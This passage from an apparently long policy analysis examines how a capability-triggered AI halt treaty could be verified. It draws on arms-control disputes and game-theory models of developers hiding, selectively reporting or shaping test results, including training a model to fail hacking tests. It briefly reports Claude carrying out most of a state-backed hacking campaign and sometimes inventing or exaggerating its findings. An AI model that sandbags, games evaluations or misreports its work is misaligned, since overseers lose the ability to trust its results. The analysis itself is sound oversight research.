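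The IAEA concluded that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, but could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste, and in February 1993 the agency demanded access to them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors had found the omission within a year, but could not make North Korea disclose what it had left out.

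Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The next year, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent a team to check the declaration. Syria then amended it more than a dozen times. The original declaration had left out a facility for making the poison ricin, for example. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. The Assad government fell that December, and the new authorities let inspectors in. The OPCW then estimated that there might be more than 100 sites connected with the program, several times as many as Assad's government had declared.

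Repeated amendments can be a sign of concealment, but an honest government with poor records would also have to make them. A treaty that punished every amendment would give parties a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected. Assessors can instead consider when a correction was made, since one that arrives before anyone asks is much less suspicious than one that follows an inspector's sample.

Physical evidence exposed North Korea, and some of the traces that inspectors found in Syria were also physical. A hidden training run leaves similar evidence in its chips, electricity use and staff, but a test result that a company decides not to report leaves almost none. Inspectors also have less time with AI. In the leader-follower example, the leader gains 48 points in a year, so an omission that took as long to expose as Syria's would come to light many generations of models too late.

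### Checking what a party leaves out

Random selection stops a developer from choosing which of its declared models assessors will test, but no method of selecting from declared models can find undeclared ones. Suppose a developer declares 20 checkpoints, two of which cross the trigger. Assessors who test three at random have a 28% chance of including at least one of the two, and would have to test eight to raise this to 65%. If ability mostly increases with training, they would do better to test the latest checkpoint and add a few random ones in case the developer has mislabeled any.

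Compute records are more useful for that. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data center records the work its chips do. Verifiers repeat a sample of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a secret training run.

The records have to be nearly complete. A data center with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1% of those chip-hours would provide about 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. An operator that accounted for 95% of its chip-hours could still have hidden a run five times that size.

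The method also depends on knowing where the chips are. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may not appear in formal records and that states may refuse to let anyone track chips in sensitive military data centers. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted computing facility "a tall order". They also describe secure modes on some chips that could confirm that the tested model is the one a company uses, but existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined government.

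Compute accounting would not reveal hidden test results, because running a model through a thousand long tasks might take only a few dozen of the 72 million chip-hours. The better remedy is for assessors to run the tests themselves and keep every score, or for evaluators inside the company to have access to its test logs.

Whistleblowers are more likely to reveal hidden models than hidden results, because more people know about the models. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A secret model with 100 people working on it would have a 63% chance of exposure within the year, while nine discarded test runs known to two engineers would have a 2% chance. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, partly because they have strong precedent. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers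 can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

Legal protection should raise that 1%. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees at large AI developers when they report serious dangers, and requires those developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. People in a state program usually have no such protection. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons program to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

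A treaty could give inspectors the right to take researchers abroad for interviews. The UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq that right in 2002, and let them take the scientists' families too, so that the government could not retaliate against relatives left behind. The war began in March 2003, before the inspectors had used this right.

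## False or exaggerated claims that a rival has crossed the trigger

A party that wants to stop a rival's training can accuse the rival of crossing the trigger. The accusation may be a lie, an exaggeration or an honest mistake, and it can help the accuser even if the assessors eventually reject it.

### What an accuser can gain

Suppose a treaty stops a party's training while inspectors investigate a credible accusation against it. In the leader-follower example, the follower falsely accuses the leader on the first day, and the inspectors take two months to clear the leader. The follower gains 10 points in that time, which shrinks the gap from 12 points to 2, and catches up in month 4 instead of month 12. A leader could use the same trick, since stopping the follower for two months would widen the gap to 20 points. If the treaty instead stops both parties during the investigation, the gap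 doesn't change, so the accuser gains much less from a false accusation.

Inspections can also expose secrets, because anyone searching for a hidden model would have to look at data centers, code and training records that a rival would want to see. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

An accuser may also want sanctions, which can outlast the evidence for them because lifting them takes a separate decision. Or it may want an excuse for its own breach. Finke's proposed agreement lets a party withdraw after extraordinary events, and a rival's alleged violation would be an obvious example.

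### Why honest accusations can be mostly wrong

Suppose a rival crosses the trigger in 5% of periods. A government's intelligence service catches 90% of crossings but raises a false alarm in 10% of the periods without a crossing. In 1,000 periods there are 50 crossings, and the service detects 45 of them. It also raises 95 false alarms in the other 950 periods. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or about 32%, are correct.

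A 32% chance of a dangerous model could easily justify an inspection, but it is a poor basis for finding that a rival has crossed the trigger. If a second source with the same error rates confirms the alarm, the chance rises to 81%, provided the two sources err independently. However, requiring both sources to agree would miss 19% of real crossings, compared with 10% for a single source.

Alarms from the same intelligence are also more likely to be right when rivals cross the trigger more often. If rivals crossed it in 30% of periods, a single alarm would be right 79% of the time. An accuser therefore has to estimate how likely a crossing was before the alarm, and a government that distrusts its rival will tend to make that estimate high.

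### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to respect the 150-kiloton limit from 1976 under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which neither had ratified. In January 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) soon used the alleged violations to argue against test-ban agreements.

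American seismologists had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from far away. They calculated a magnitude from the strength of P waves, which are seismic waves that travel through the Earth's interior. To convert that magnitude into a yield, they needed explosions of known size for comparison. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, explain that the United States had published enough yields from Nevada to work out the relationship there, but the geology of the Soviet sites was different. The relatively hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The colder rock beneath the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan absorbs less, so a smaller explosion there can produce the same magnitude.

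Widely used formulas for hard rock at the two sites, with the yield Y in kilotons, are:

- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
- Eastern Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. The Nevada formula converts that magnitude to log₁₀ Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or about 465 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to be about three times the limit.

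American officials corrected for the difference between the sites, but not by enough. The formulas imply that they should have subtracted about 0.4 from the magnitude of a 150-kiloton Soviet test. If they had subtracted only 0.2, the test would still have looked like about 265 kilotons. Averaging over more tests would not have helped, because the error was always in the same direction.

Other evidence available at the time, from surface waves that travel along the Earth's crust, suggested that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons and nearly identical in size. One would expect this pattern from a country testing right up to a limit it meant to obey. The CIA changed its method in 1986 and lowered its estimates, but the administration kept making the charge. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988),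 a study for Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance.

The original estimate may have been an honest mistake, since the geology was uncertain, but politics probably helped it last so long. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that verification is partly a political judgment, because how much proof people want depends on how much they value the treaty and how likely they think cheating is. An official who disliked the treaty could demand far more certainty than a supporter would from the same seismic record.

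The two countries settled the matter by measuring explosions together. In 1988, American scientists went to the Soviet test site and Soviet scientists went to Nevada. They recorded seismic waves and also buried a cable near the explosive. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and scientists can calculate the yield from the wave's speed without making assumptions about the deep rock. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on June 1, 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) attributes the treaty's ratification that December to the success of the joint experiments.

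AI tests have a similar calibration problem. Open models trail closed ones by more on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that the same public score may mean less ability in one model than in another. An accuser that judged a rival's model by its public score could therefore overestimate the danger in good faith. The parties could reduce that risk by testing a few models together before anyone makes an accusation, as the nuclear powers eventually did with explosions. They would have to repeat the joint tests often, because models change much faster than the geology of a nuclear test site.

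### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In March 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for small artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

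The aluminum tubes that Iraq tried to buy had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official American inquiry into the intelligence failure. Army weapons experts wrongly told the CIA that the tubes were poor choices for rockets, which reassured the agency that they were meant for a nuclear program. In October 2002, a joint estimate by the intelligence agencies recorded the dissents but gave the majority view that the tubes were "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear program.

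President Bush had already told the United Nations in September that Iraq had tried to buy tubes "used to enrich uranium for a nuclear weapon". That statement presented a disputed judgment about the tubes' purpose as fact. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that administration officials played down the two departments' dissents.

The inspectors reached a different conclusion after about three months in Iraq. *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the IAEA's report to the Security Council on March 7, 2003, said that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. Inspectors had examined design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and interviewed Iraqi staff. The IAEA also found that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. After the war,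 an American-led search team found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons program after 1991, and judged that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

The WMD Commission blamed the analysts' assumptions and found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgments. In 1991, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was much more advanced than the agencies had thought, and analysts were afraid of underestimating it again. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA treated this as a likely cover story. The commission concluded that the analysts' theory was almost impossible to disprove.

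Such a theory makes an alarm worthless as evidence, because the alarm will sound whether or not the rival has crossed the trigger. If a crossing had a 5% chance before the alarm, it still has a 5% chance afterwards. Consulting more agencies doesn't help much if they share the same assumption, or if one agency becomes more confident because of another's mistake.

AI assessors could make the same mistake. A low score on a hacking test might mean that a model is harmless, or that its developer trained it to fail. The second explanation is sometimes right, but an accuser should have to state in advance what result would count against the accusation.

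### A suspected Chinese nuclear test

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on June 22, 2020. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis from the Polish research institute PISM, he said China hid the test by "decoupling", which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic waves.

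The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Its head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On February 17, another American official added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had picked up two events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly the smallest test the network can identify. The CTBTO could not determine their cause with confidence.

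A rough calculation shows why the data cannot settle the question. If the formula for eastern Kazakhstan applied to such a small event in western China, a magnitude of 2.75 would correspond to an ordinary explosion of about 5 tonnes. But decoupling can weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70, so the same magnitude could come from a muffled test of nearly 400 tonnes. Small earthquakes also produce signals of this size.

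China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited Floyd's first statement in rejecting the charge, but that statement did not clear China because the network cannot reliably identify a test that small. The American evidence did not prove the charge either. PISM noted that no other government had confirmed the charge, though it was consistent with earlier speculation by independent experts.

The accusation could also help the United States justify resuming nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that DiNanno mentioned President Trump's announcement about American nuclear testing just before discussing the alleged Chinese tests. China said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume testing, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). The United States could have had that motive even if the charge was true.

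On-site inspectors might have learned more, but the CTBTO cannot send any because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force. The Vienna research center VCDNP (2026) adds that checking is even harder because years have passed since the alleged test. An AI treaty would need rules for such cases from the start, including what happens when assessors can neither confirm nor rule out an accusation.

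### Two accusations about Chinese AI

Two recent American accusations against China involving AI show how hard it is for outsiders to check claims based on a company's private records, though neither alleges that a Chinese model crossed a capability trigger.

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. They said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

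The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory named the models each company had targeted and described how the companies had disguised their requests, for example with fraudulent accounts and resellers that removed identifying data. But the best evidence would be the account records of American AI companies, which compete with the accused. Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had strongly promoted the investigation. In February, Anthropic alleged that three of the Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

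President Trump's science adviser made an earlier version of the charge in July, accusing Moonshot of copying Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several experts complained of a lack of evidence and argued that copyright does not protect a model's outputs. A Moonshot employee pointed out that Fable 5 became public only 15 days before Kimi K3 launched. That makes it implausible that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable 5's outputs, but 15 days might be enough to use some of them in the last stages of training.

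China's foreign ministry called the September accusations unfounded (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Its commerce ministry also called them groundless, but defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That defense is an argument about what the rules should be. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, published before the advisory, also describes distillation as an industry standard and says that using closed models for it falls in a gray area of their terms of service.

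Chinese companies probably do distill American models. Toner (2026), a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of it. Whether this amounts to theft is much more debatable, and so is how much it explains China's progress. An accuser can mix these claims so that good evidence for one seems to support the others.

An accusation of distillation could bring penalties even if no international body had confirmed it. In July, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that the distinction between distillation and open AI development could become a basis for action against Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress those companies. An accuser under a halt treaty would also have to expect retaliation, which might discourage some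 true accusations as well as some false ones.

The other accusation came from Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude Code programming tool to try to break into about 30 organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only at a few important decisions. It also said that Claude had sometimes invented results or exaggerated its findings.

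Anthropic described the stages of the attack but did not publish the technical traces, such as network addresses and malicious files, that security teams normally use to check for the same intruders. Some security researchers complained that they could not verify the account, and doubted that the AI had worked so independently. China's foreign ministry responded that China opposes hacking. Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect the victims and its detection methods, but outsiders had to trust its account of who the attackers were and how much of the work the AI did.

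Under a halt treaty, Anthropic's report would count more against the United States than against China. The Chinese group allegedly chose the targets, but an American model, Claude, did the hacking, so a rival could cite the report to argue that Claude had crossed a cyber trigger. The report is more credible as a warning about AI because it reflected badly on Anthropic's product, although it also supported the company's case for tighter security.

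### Penalties for abusive requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty both have rules to deter frivolous or abusive inspection requests. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The treaty organization's council can block a request it considers abusive. If the inspection goes ahead, the council can later decide whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. The accused country can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through "managed access", for example by covering sensitive equipment or letting inspectors see only a random selection of rooms.

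The test-ban treaty allows heavier penalties than the chemical weapons treaty. Its council could make an abusive accuser pay for the inspection preparations, or suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council. There is little evidence about how well either treaty's rules work, because by 2025 no country had requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, and the test-ban treaty's penalties cannot apply until it enters into force.

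Making accusers pay for inspections would hardly deter false accusations in AI. If an inspection cost $20 million and delaying a rival by two months was worth $2 billion, the accuser would still profit by $1.98 billion. Suspending the accuser's right to request inspections would hurt it more, but then a real crossing that only the suspended country had detected might go unreported.

Heavy penalties for every mistake would also deter honest accusers. Let W be the value to a country of giving a correct warning, and C the penalty for a wrong one. If its warning has a 32% chance of being right, the country should give it only when 0.32W is greater than 0.68C, so a penalty above about half of W would deter it. If a second independent source raised that chance to 81%, the country could risk a penalty of up to about four times W. A moderate penalty might encourage countries to check their evidence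 first, but the accuser alone would bear the penalty, while every country would share the benefit of a true warning.

A treaty should penalize countries that forge documents or hide dissent, but not those that disclose their doubts and turn out to be wrong. It could require accusers to give assessors their raw data and any dissenting opinions from their own experts, in confidence if necessary. Under this rule, inspectors in the Iraqi case would have seen the Energy Department's objections at once. The rule would be harder to enforce against a government that never wrote down its doubts.

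Negotiators can also make false accusations less useful to the accuser. Inspectors from countries without competing AI companies would have less use for any secrets they saw. And if the accuser had to pause its own training during the inspection, the follower in the example would still be 12 points behind after two months, instead of 2 points. A government that sincerely feared a disaster might accept that pause. But the follower could avoid pausing by persuading an ally with no advanced models to make the accusation. Requiring every country with comparable models to pause would close that loophole, but anyone who wanted to stop AI development altogether could then try to do so through repeated accusations.

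## What assessors can learn from parties with a stake in the result

Assessors weighing an accusation or a developer's denial get much of their information from people who want a particular finding. They can't ignore these people, because few others know the models as well. Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from a biased expert, and how that changes when the expert can prove claims or design the test.

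The basic model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The sender's bias is the difference between the action it wants and the one the receiver would choose with the same knowledge. The message is cheap talk, meaning that neither party gains or loses from the message itself and the receiver cannot check it. In the examples below, the sender is usually a developer that knows how dangerous its model is, and the receiver is an assessor who decides what to do about it.

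### Why a biased developer can give only a rough report

Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The assessor wants a response exactly as strong as the danger, and its loss is the square of the difference. The developer wants a response 0.1 lower than the assessor does, and its loss is the square of the distance from that ideal. Both know all of this.

An assessor can't rely on a developer's exact reports. If the assessor believed the reported number, a developer whose model was at 0.6 would report 0.5. The assessor would learn to add 0.1, so the developer would report 0.4, and so on until the reports carried no information.

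A developer can be honest when its report is vaguer. Suppose it says only "low" or "high", with the split at 0.7. Models below 0.7 have an average danger of 0.35 and those above it average 0.85, so the assessor responds to "low" with 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.7 wants a response of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the messages. It prefers to say "low" if its model is below 0.7 and "high" if it is above, so it has no reason to lie and the assessor can believe it.

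A split at 0.5 would fail. The responses would be 0.25 and 0.75, and a developer at 0.55 would want 0.45, which is closer to 0.25. It would therefore say "low" when it should say "high". In general, a developer at the split point *a* wants *a* − 0.1, which must equal the midpoint between the two responses, *a*/2 and (1 + *a*)/2. The only solution is *a* = 0.7.

Nor is there room for a third message. For the developer to be indifferent at every split, each interval has to be shorter than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Three intervals would need lengths of 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07, which is impossible. A smaller bias leaves room for more detail:

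| Developer's bias | Messages in the best case | Splits | Share of the assessor's expected squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0% |

With any of these biases, the assessor could also ignore the developer completely. The developer would then have no reason to say anything meaningful, so the assessor would be right not to listen. The table therefore shows the most that cheap talk can achieve.

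The problem is reversed for an accuser with the opposite bias. If a rival wants the response to be 0.1 higher than it should be, the split moves to 0.3, and the rival reports "high" for everything above that.

The developer is also worse off when the assessor doesn't believe it. With a bias of 0.1, its expected loss is 0.041 if it can give only a rough report and 0.010 if it always tells the exact truth and the assessor believes it. A developer that doesn't yet know how dangerous its next model will be could therefore gain from a rule that forces it to report honestly.

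The assessor would do better still to let the developer choose the response. The response would then always be 0.1 too low, for a squared error of 0.010, compared with 0.031 when the assessor acts on a rough report. This supports self-regulation only when the developer's bias is modest. If the bias is above about 0.29, the assessor would do better to ignore the developer than to let it decide.

### When the only choice is to halt or continue

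A capability-triggered halt usually leaves less room for compromise. Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The assessor would halt training if the danger were above 0.5, and the developer only if it were above 0.7. The developer recommends "continue" for every model up to 0.7. Those models have an average danger of 0.35, so the assessor follows the advice. The assessor also follows the advice to halt, because models above 0.7 have an average danger of 0.85.

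So the developer's cutoff prevails even though the assessor knows about the bias and makes the decision. One case in five falls between 0.5 and 0.7 and is a missed halt, which means two fifths of the models that should have been stopped are not. Asking for more detail wouldn't help, because a developer whose model is at 0.6 would say whatever led the assessor to let training continue.

The missed cases are the milder ones. If the harm from a missed halt is proportional to how far the danger exceeds 0.5, the assessor still gets 84% of the benefit of perfect information. But missed halts could do much more harm if danger rises steeply just above the trigger.

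A more cautious assessor might learn nothing. If it wanted to halt whenever the expected danger was above 0.3, it would halt even when the developer advised continuing, because the average danger after that advice would still be 0.35. It would therefore halt every time, wrongly stopping the 30% of models below 0.3. The developer would then have a strong reason to offer evidence that the assessor could check.

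### Asking a second expert

An assessor who doubts the developer can also ask a rival. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends the cheap-talk model to two experts who both know the danger exactly, speak publicly in turn, and have biases that the assessor knows.

When the experts are biased in opposite directions, the assessor can use each to check the other. Suppose the developer speaks first and wants a lower response, and the rival speaks second and wants the response to be 0.1 higher than it should be. The assessor adopts the developer's number unless the rival's is at least 0.2 higher, in which case it adopts the rival's.

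If the true danger is 0.5, the rival would like a response of 0.6. When the developer honestly reports 0.5, the rival can overrule it only by naming 0.7 or more, which is no closer to 0.6, so it lets the report stand. If the developer reports 0.45, the rival can name 0.65, which is much closer to 0.6 than 0.45 is. The developer then gets a response further from what it wants than if it had told the truth.

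This works for any danger below 0.8. Above that, the rival would have to name a number greater than 1 to overrule an honest report, so its threat disappears and the assessor learns only that the danger is between 0.8 and 1. Even so, the expected squared error falls from 0.031 to less than 0.001.

There are limits to what assessors can learn this way. Krishna and Morgan proved that two experts never reveal everything, and that two extremists reveal nothing. In this example, an extremist is anyone with a bias of at least 0.5, which might include both a developer trying to save its business and a rival trying to shut it down. The rival would also have to know the developer's model as well as the developer does, which is unlikely unless the treaty gives it access.

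The method also requires the assessor to have options between halting and continuing. Suppose it can only halt or continue, and the developer wants a halt when the danger is above 0.7, while the rival wants one when it is above 0.3. Anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the developer argues for continuing and the rival argues for a halt, so the assessor can't tell from their arguments whether the danger is 0.4 or 0.6. But it can infer from their disagreement that the danger is in this middle range, where it has the most to gain from doing its own tests.

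Experts biased in the same direction are less useful. Krishna and Morgan showed that an assessor with two such experts does best by consulting only the less biased one. In their example, where the biases are 0.025 and 0.11, consulting the less biased expert alone leaves an expected squared error of 0.008. When both experts' messages affect the decision, the error is at least 0.025, about three times as high. An assessor might therefore learn no more from two leading companies that both want a late halt than from the less biased one alone.

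These models put danger on a single scale. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that with several scales and more than one expert, full honesty is usually possible, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose an AI model poses both a cyber danger and a biological one. One expert wants a weaker response to the cyber danger but has no stake in the biological one, while the other wants a weaker response to the biological danger but has no stake in the cyber one. The assessor can ask each expert only about the danger in which it has no stake.

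The experts can be biased about both dangers, as long as their biases point in different directions. Battaglini showed this in an earlier version that assumed squared losses and simultaneous reports. The assessor frames the questions so that each expert can shift the response only in a direction in which it has no bias. The method would fail if both experts wanted weaker responses to the two dangers in the same proportion.

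This method would fail if either danger could trigger the same halt, because a developer that only wants to keep training would have a reason to understate both. It would work better if a treaty had a separate remedy for each danger, such as restricting who can use a model with dangerous biological knowledge and tightening security around one that can hack.

### When the developer can prove its results

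Sometimes a developer has evidence that it can withhold but not falsify, such as test logs signed by an independent laboratory. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of this case to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

Suppose every developer has a verified danger score, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and wants the assessor to think its model is as safe as possible. If the assessor assumed that silent developers had an average score of 0.5, every developer with a lower score would publish it. The remaining silent developers would then have an average score of 0.75, so those with scores between 0.5 and 0.75 would publish too. This continues until only the developer with the most dangerous model has no reason to publish. The assessor can then infer that developer's score from its silence, and so learns every score without forcing anyone to disclose.

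The reasoning depends on the assessor being sure that the developer has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that managers can get away with withholding bad news if investors think the managers may have no news. If *q* is the chance that the developer has no result, a developer that does have one hides any score above 1/(1 + √*q*), and the assessor treats silence as a score at that level. The developer hides everything above 0.67 when *q* is 25%, above 0.83 when it is 4%, and above 0.91 when it is 1%.

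Even a small chance of an innocent explanation for a missing result lets a developer hide its worst results, which are the ones assessors most need to find under a halt agreement. A developer can create that chance by not running the test, or by having a commercial reason for secrecy, like the one Anthropic gave for its redactions. Compulsory tests on a fixed schedule would reduce *q*, because the assessor would know a result existed.

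Developers can also avoid a halt by staying silent when the assessor's only choice is to halt or continue. Suppose the assessor would halt only above 0.6. If every developer stayed silent, the assessor would have to go by the average danger, 0.5, and would let training continue. Developers with good scores would therefore gain nothing by publishing them. If the treaty treated a missing result as a score above 0.6, every developer below 0.6 would publish, and only those that should stop would stay silent. But this rule would put the burden of proof on developers, which would be unfair to one that had no reliable test to run.

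### Warnings that a rival can hear

A developer that wants to warn assessors about a danger may stay silent because the warning would also show competitors how far it has got. Anthropic did disclose a danger in April 2026, when it revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model while defenders fixed them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing".

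*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of danger and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders reduce the risk of an accident, but a rival may conclude that the laboratory has made a breakthrough and speed up its own research. A laboratory with an advanced project loses more if a rival speeds up, so it has more reason to stay silent.

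In Ding's numerical example, one evaluation in five finds a danger. Advanced laboratories publish 18% of these findings and less advanced ones publish 28%. After a warning, the rival speeds up 61% of the time. Outsiders learn very little from silence, as Dye's argument would predict, because it lowers the chance that a laboratory has found a danger only from 20% to about 16%.

Rewarding laboratories for reporting can make accidents more likely. When Ding raises the total benefit of reporting from 4 to 7 units, advanced laboratories publish a third of their findings and the others publish half, but the rival now speeds up after every warning, so the warnings increase the risk of an accident overall. Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because a laboratory issues a warning only when it expects the warning to prevent more harm than it causes.

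A confidential channel does better, even though it reaches fewer defenders. With the benefit of a public warning at 4, both kinds of laboratory report just under a third of their findings, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Accident risk falls more than six times as much. These figures illustrate how the incentives work and are not estimates for real companies. They assume the confidential channel never leaks.

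Under a halt treaty, confidentiality would last only until the finding. Every party would infer from a general halt that someone had crossed the trigger, so a leader that expected its report to cause a halt would still have to consider what its rivals would learn. Ding also suggests that an oversight body keep confidential logs of compulsory evaluations, so that it can see what laboratories chose not to publish.

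Laboratories may also doubt each other's warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two laboratories that each receive private evidence of danger and decide whether to share it. Both may wait for too much evidence before acting because they fear losing their place in the race. If a laboratory shares only its most alarming evidence, its rival becomes less willing to trust any of it. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

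### When the developer designs the test

A developer that chooses the test can influence assessors even if it must publish every result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a case and must report the outcome honestly. The prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted, even though the judge knows that only 30% are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

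The same numbers work for a developer that wants clearance. Suppose 30% of models are safe, and an assessor clears a model if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test, the assessor clears nothing. With a perfect test, it clears 30% of models. The developer's best choice is a test that passes every safe model and three in seven of the dangerous ones. For every 100 models, the results would be:

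| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 | 0 |
| Dangerous | 30 | 40 |

A model that passes is exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the assessor clears it, and 60% of models get through. Nobody has deceived the assessor, who knows how the test works and interprets the results correctly. But the assessor is no better off than it would be without a test. Out of every 100 models, it would wrongly halt 30 safe ones if it halted everything, and with the test it wrongly clears 30 dangerous ones.

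Raising the bar for clearance helps a lot. The share of models the developer can get through is at most 30% divided by the bar, so raising the bar from 50% to 75% reduces that share from 60% to 40%, and raising it to 90% reduces it to 33%. All of the safe models still pass, because the developer responds to a higher bar by designing a more accurate test. In practice, the developer may not be able to design a test that accurate, and then a high bar would also block safe models.

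Developers of general-purpose AI often control how evidence about risk is produced. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall) warns that developers may have incentives to prevent, conceal or distort that evidence, as tobacco, drug and chemical companies have done. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender, here the developer, cannot hide or change a result once it has chosen the test, so their model does not cover concealment or distortion. A developer that runs a test ten times and reports only the lowest score breaks that assumption.

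*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers a case between an honest test and cheap talk, in which the sender can sometimes replace an official report with a message of its choice. Suppose the developer can replace a fixed share of test reports with a pass, and the assessor knows that share. If the share is at most three sevenths (about 43%), the developer can still get 60% of models cleared by making the official test stricter. Above that share, a pass no longer convinces the assessor, who clears no models.

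A developer therefore gains from corrupting the testing body only if the assessor underestimates how corrupt it is. If the developer has replaced a fifth of the reports and the assessor thinks they are all genuine, 68 of the 100 models pass, and 38 of those are dangerous.

### Where AI breaks the models' assumptions

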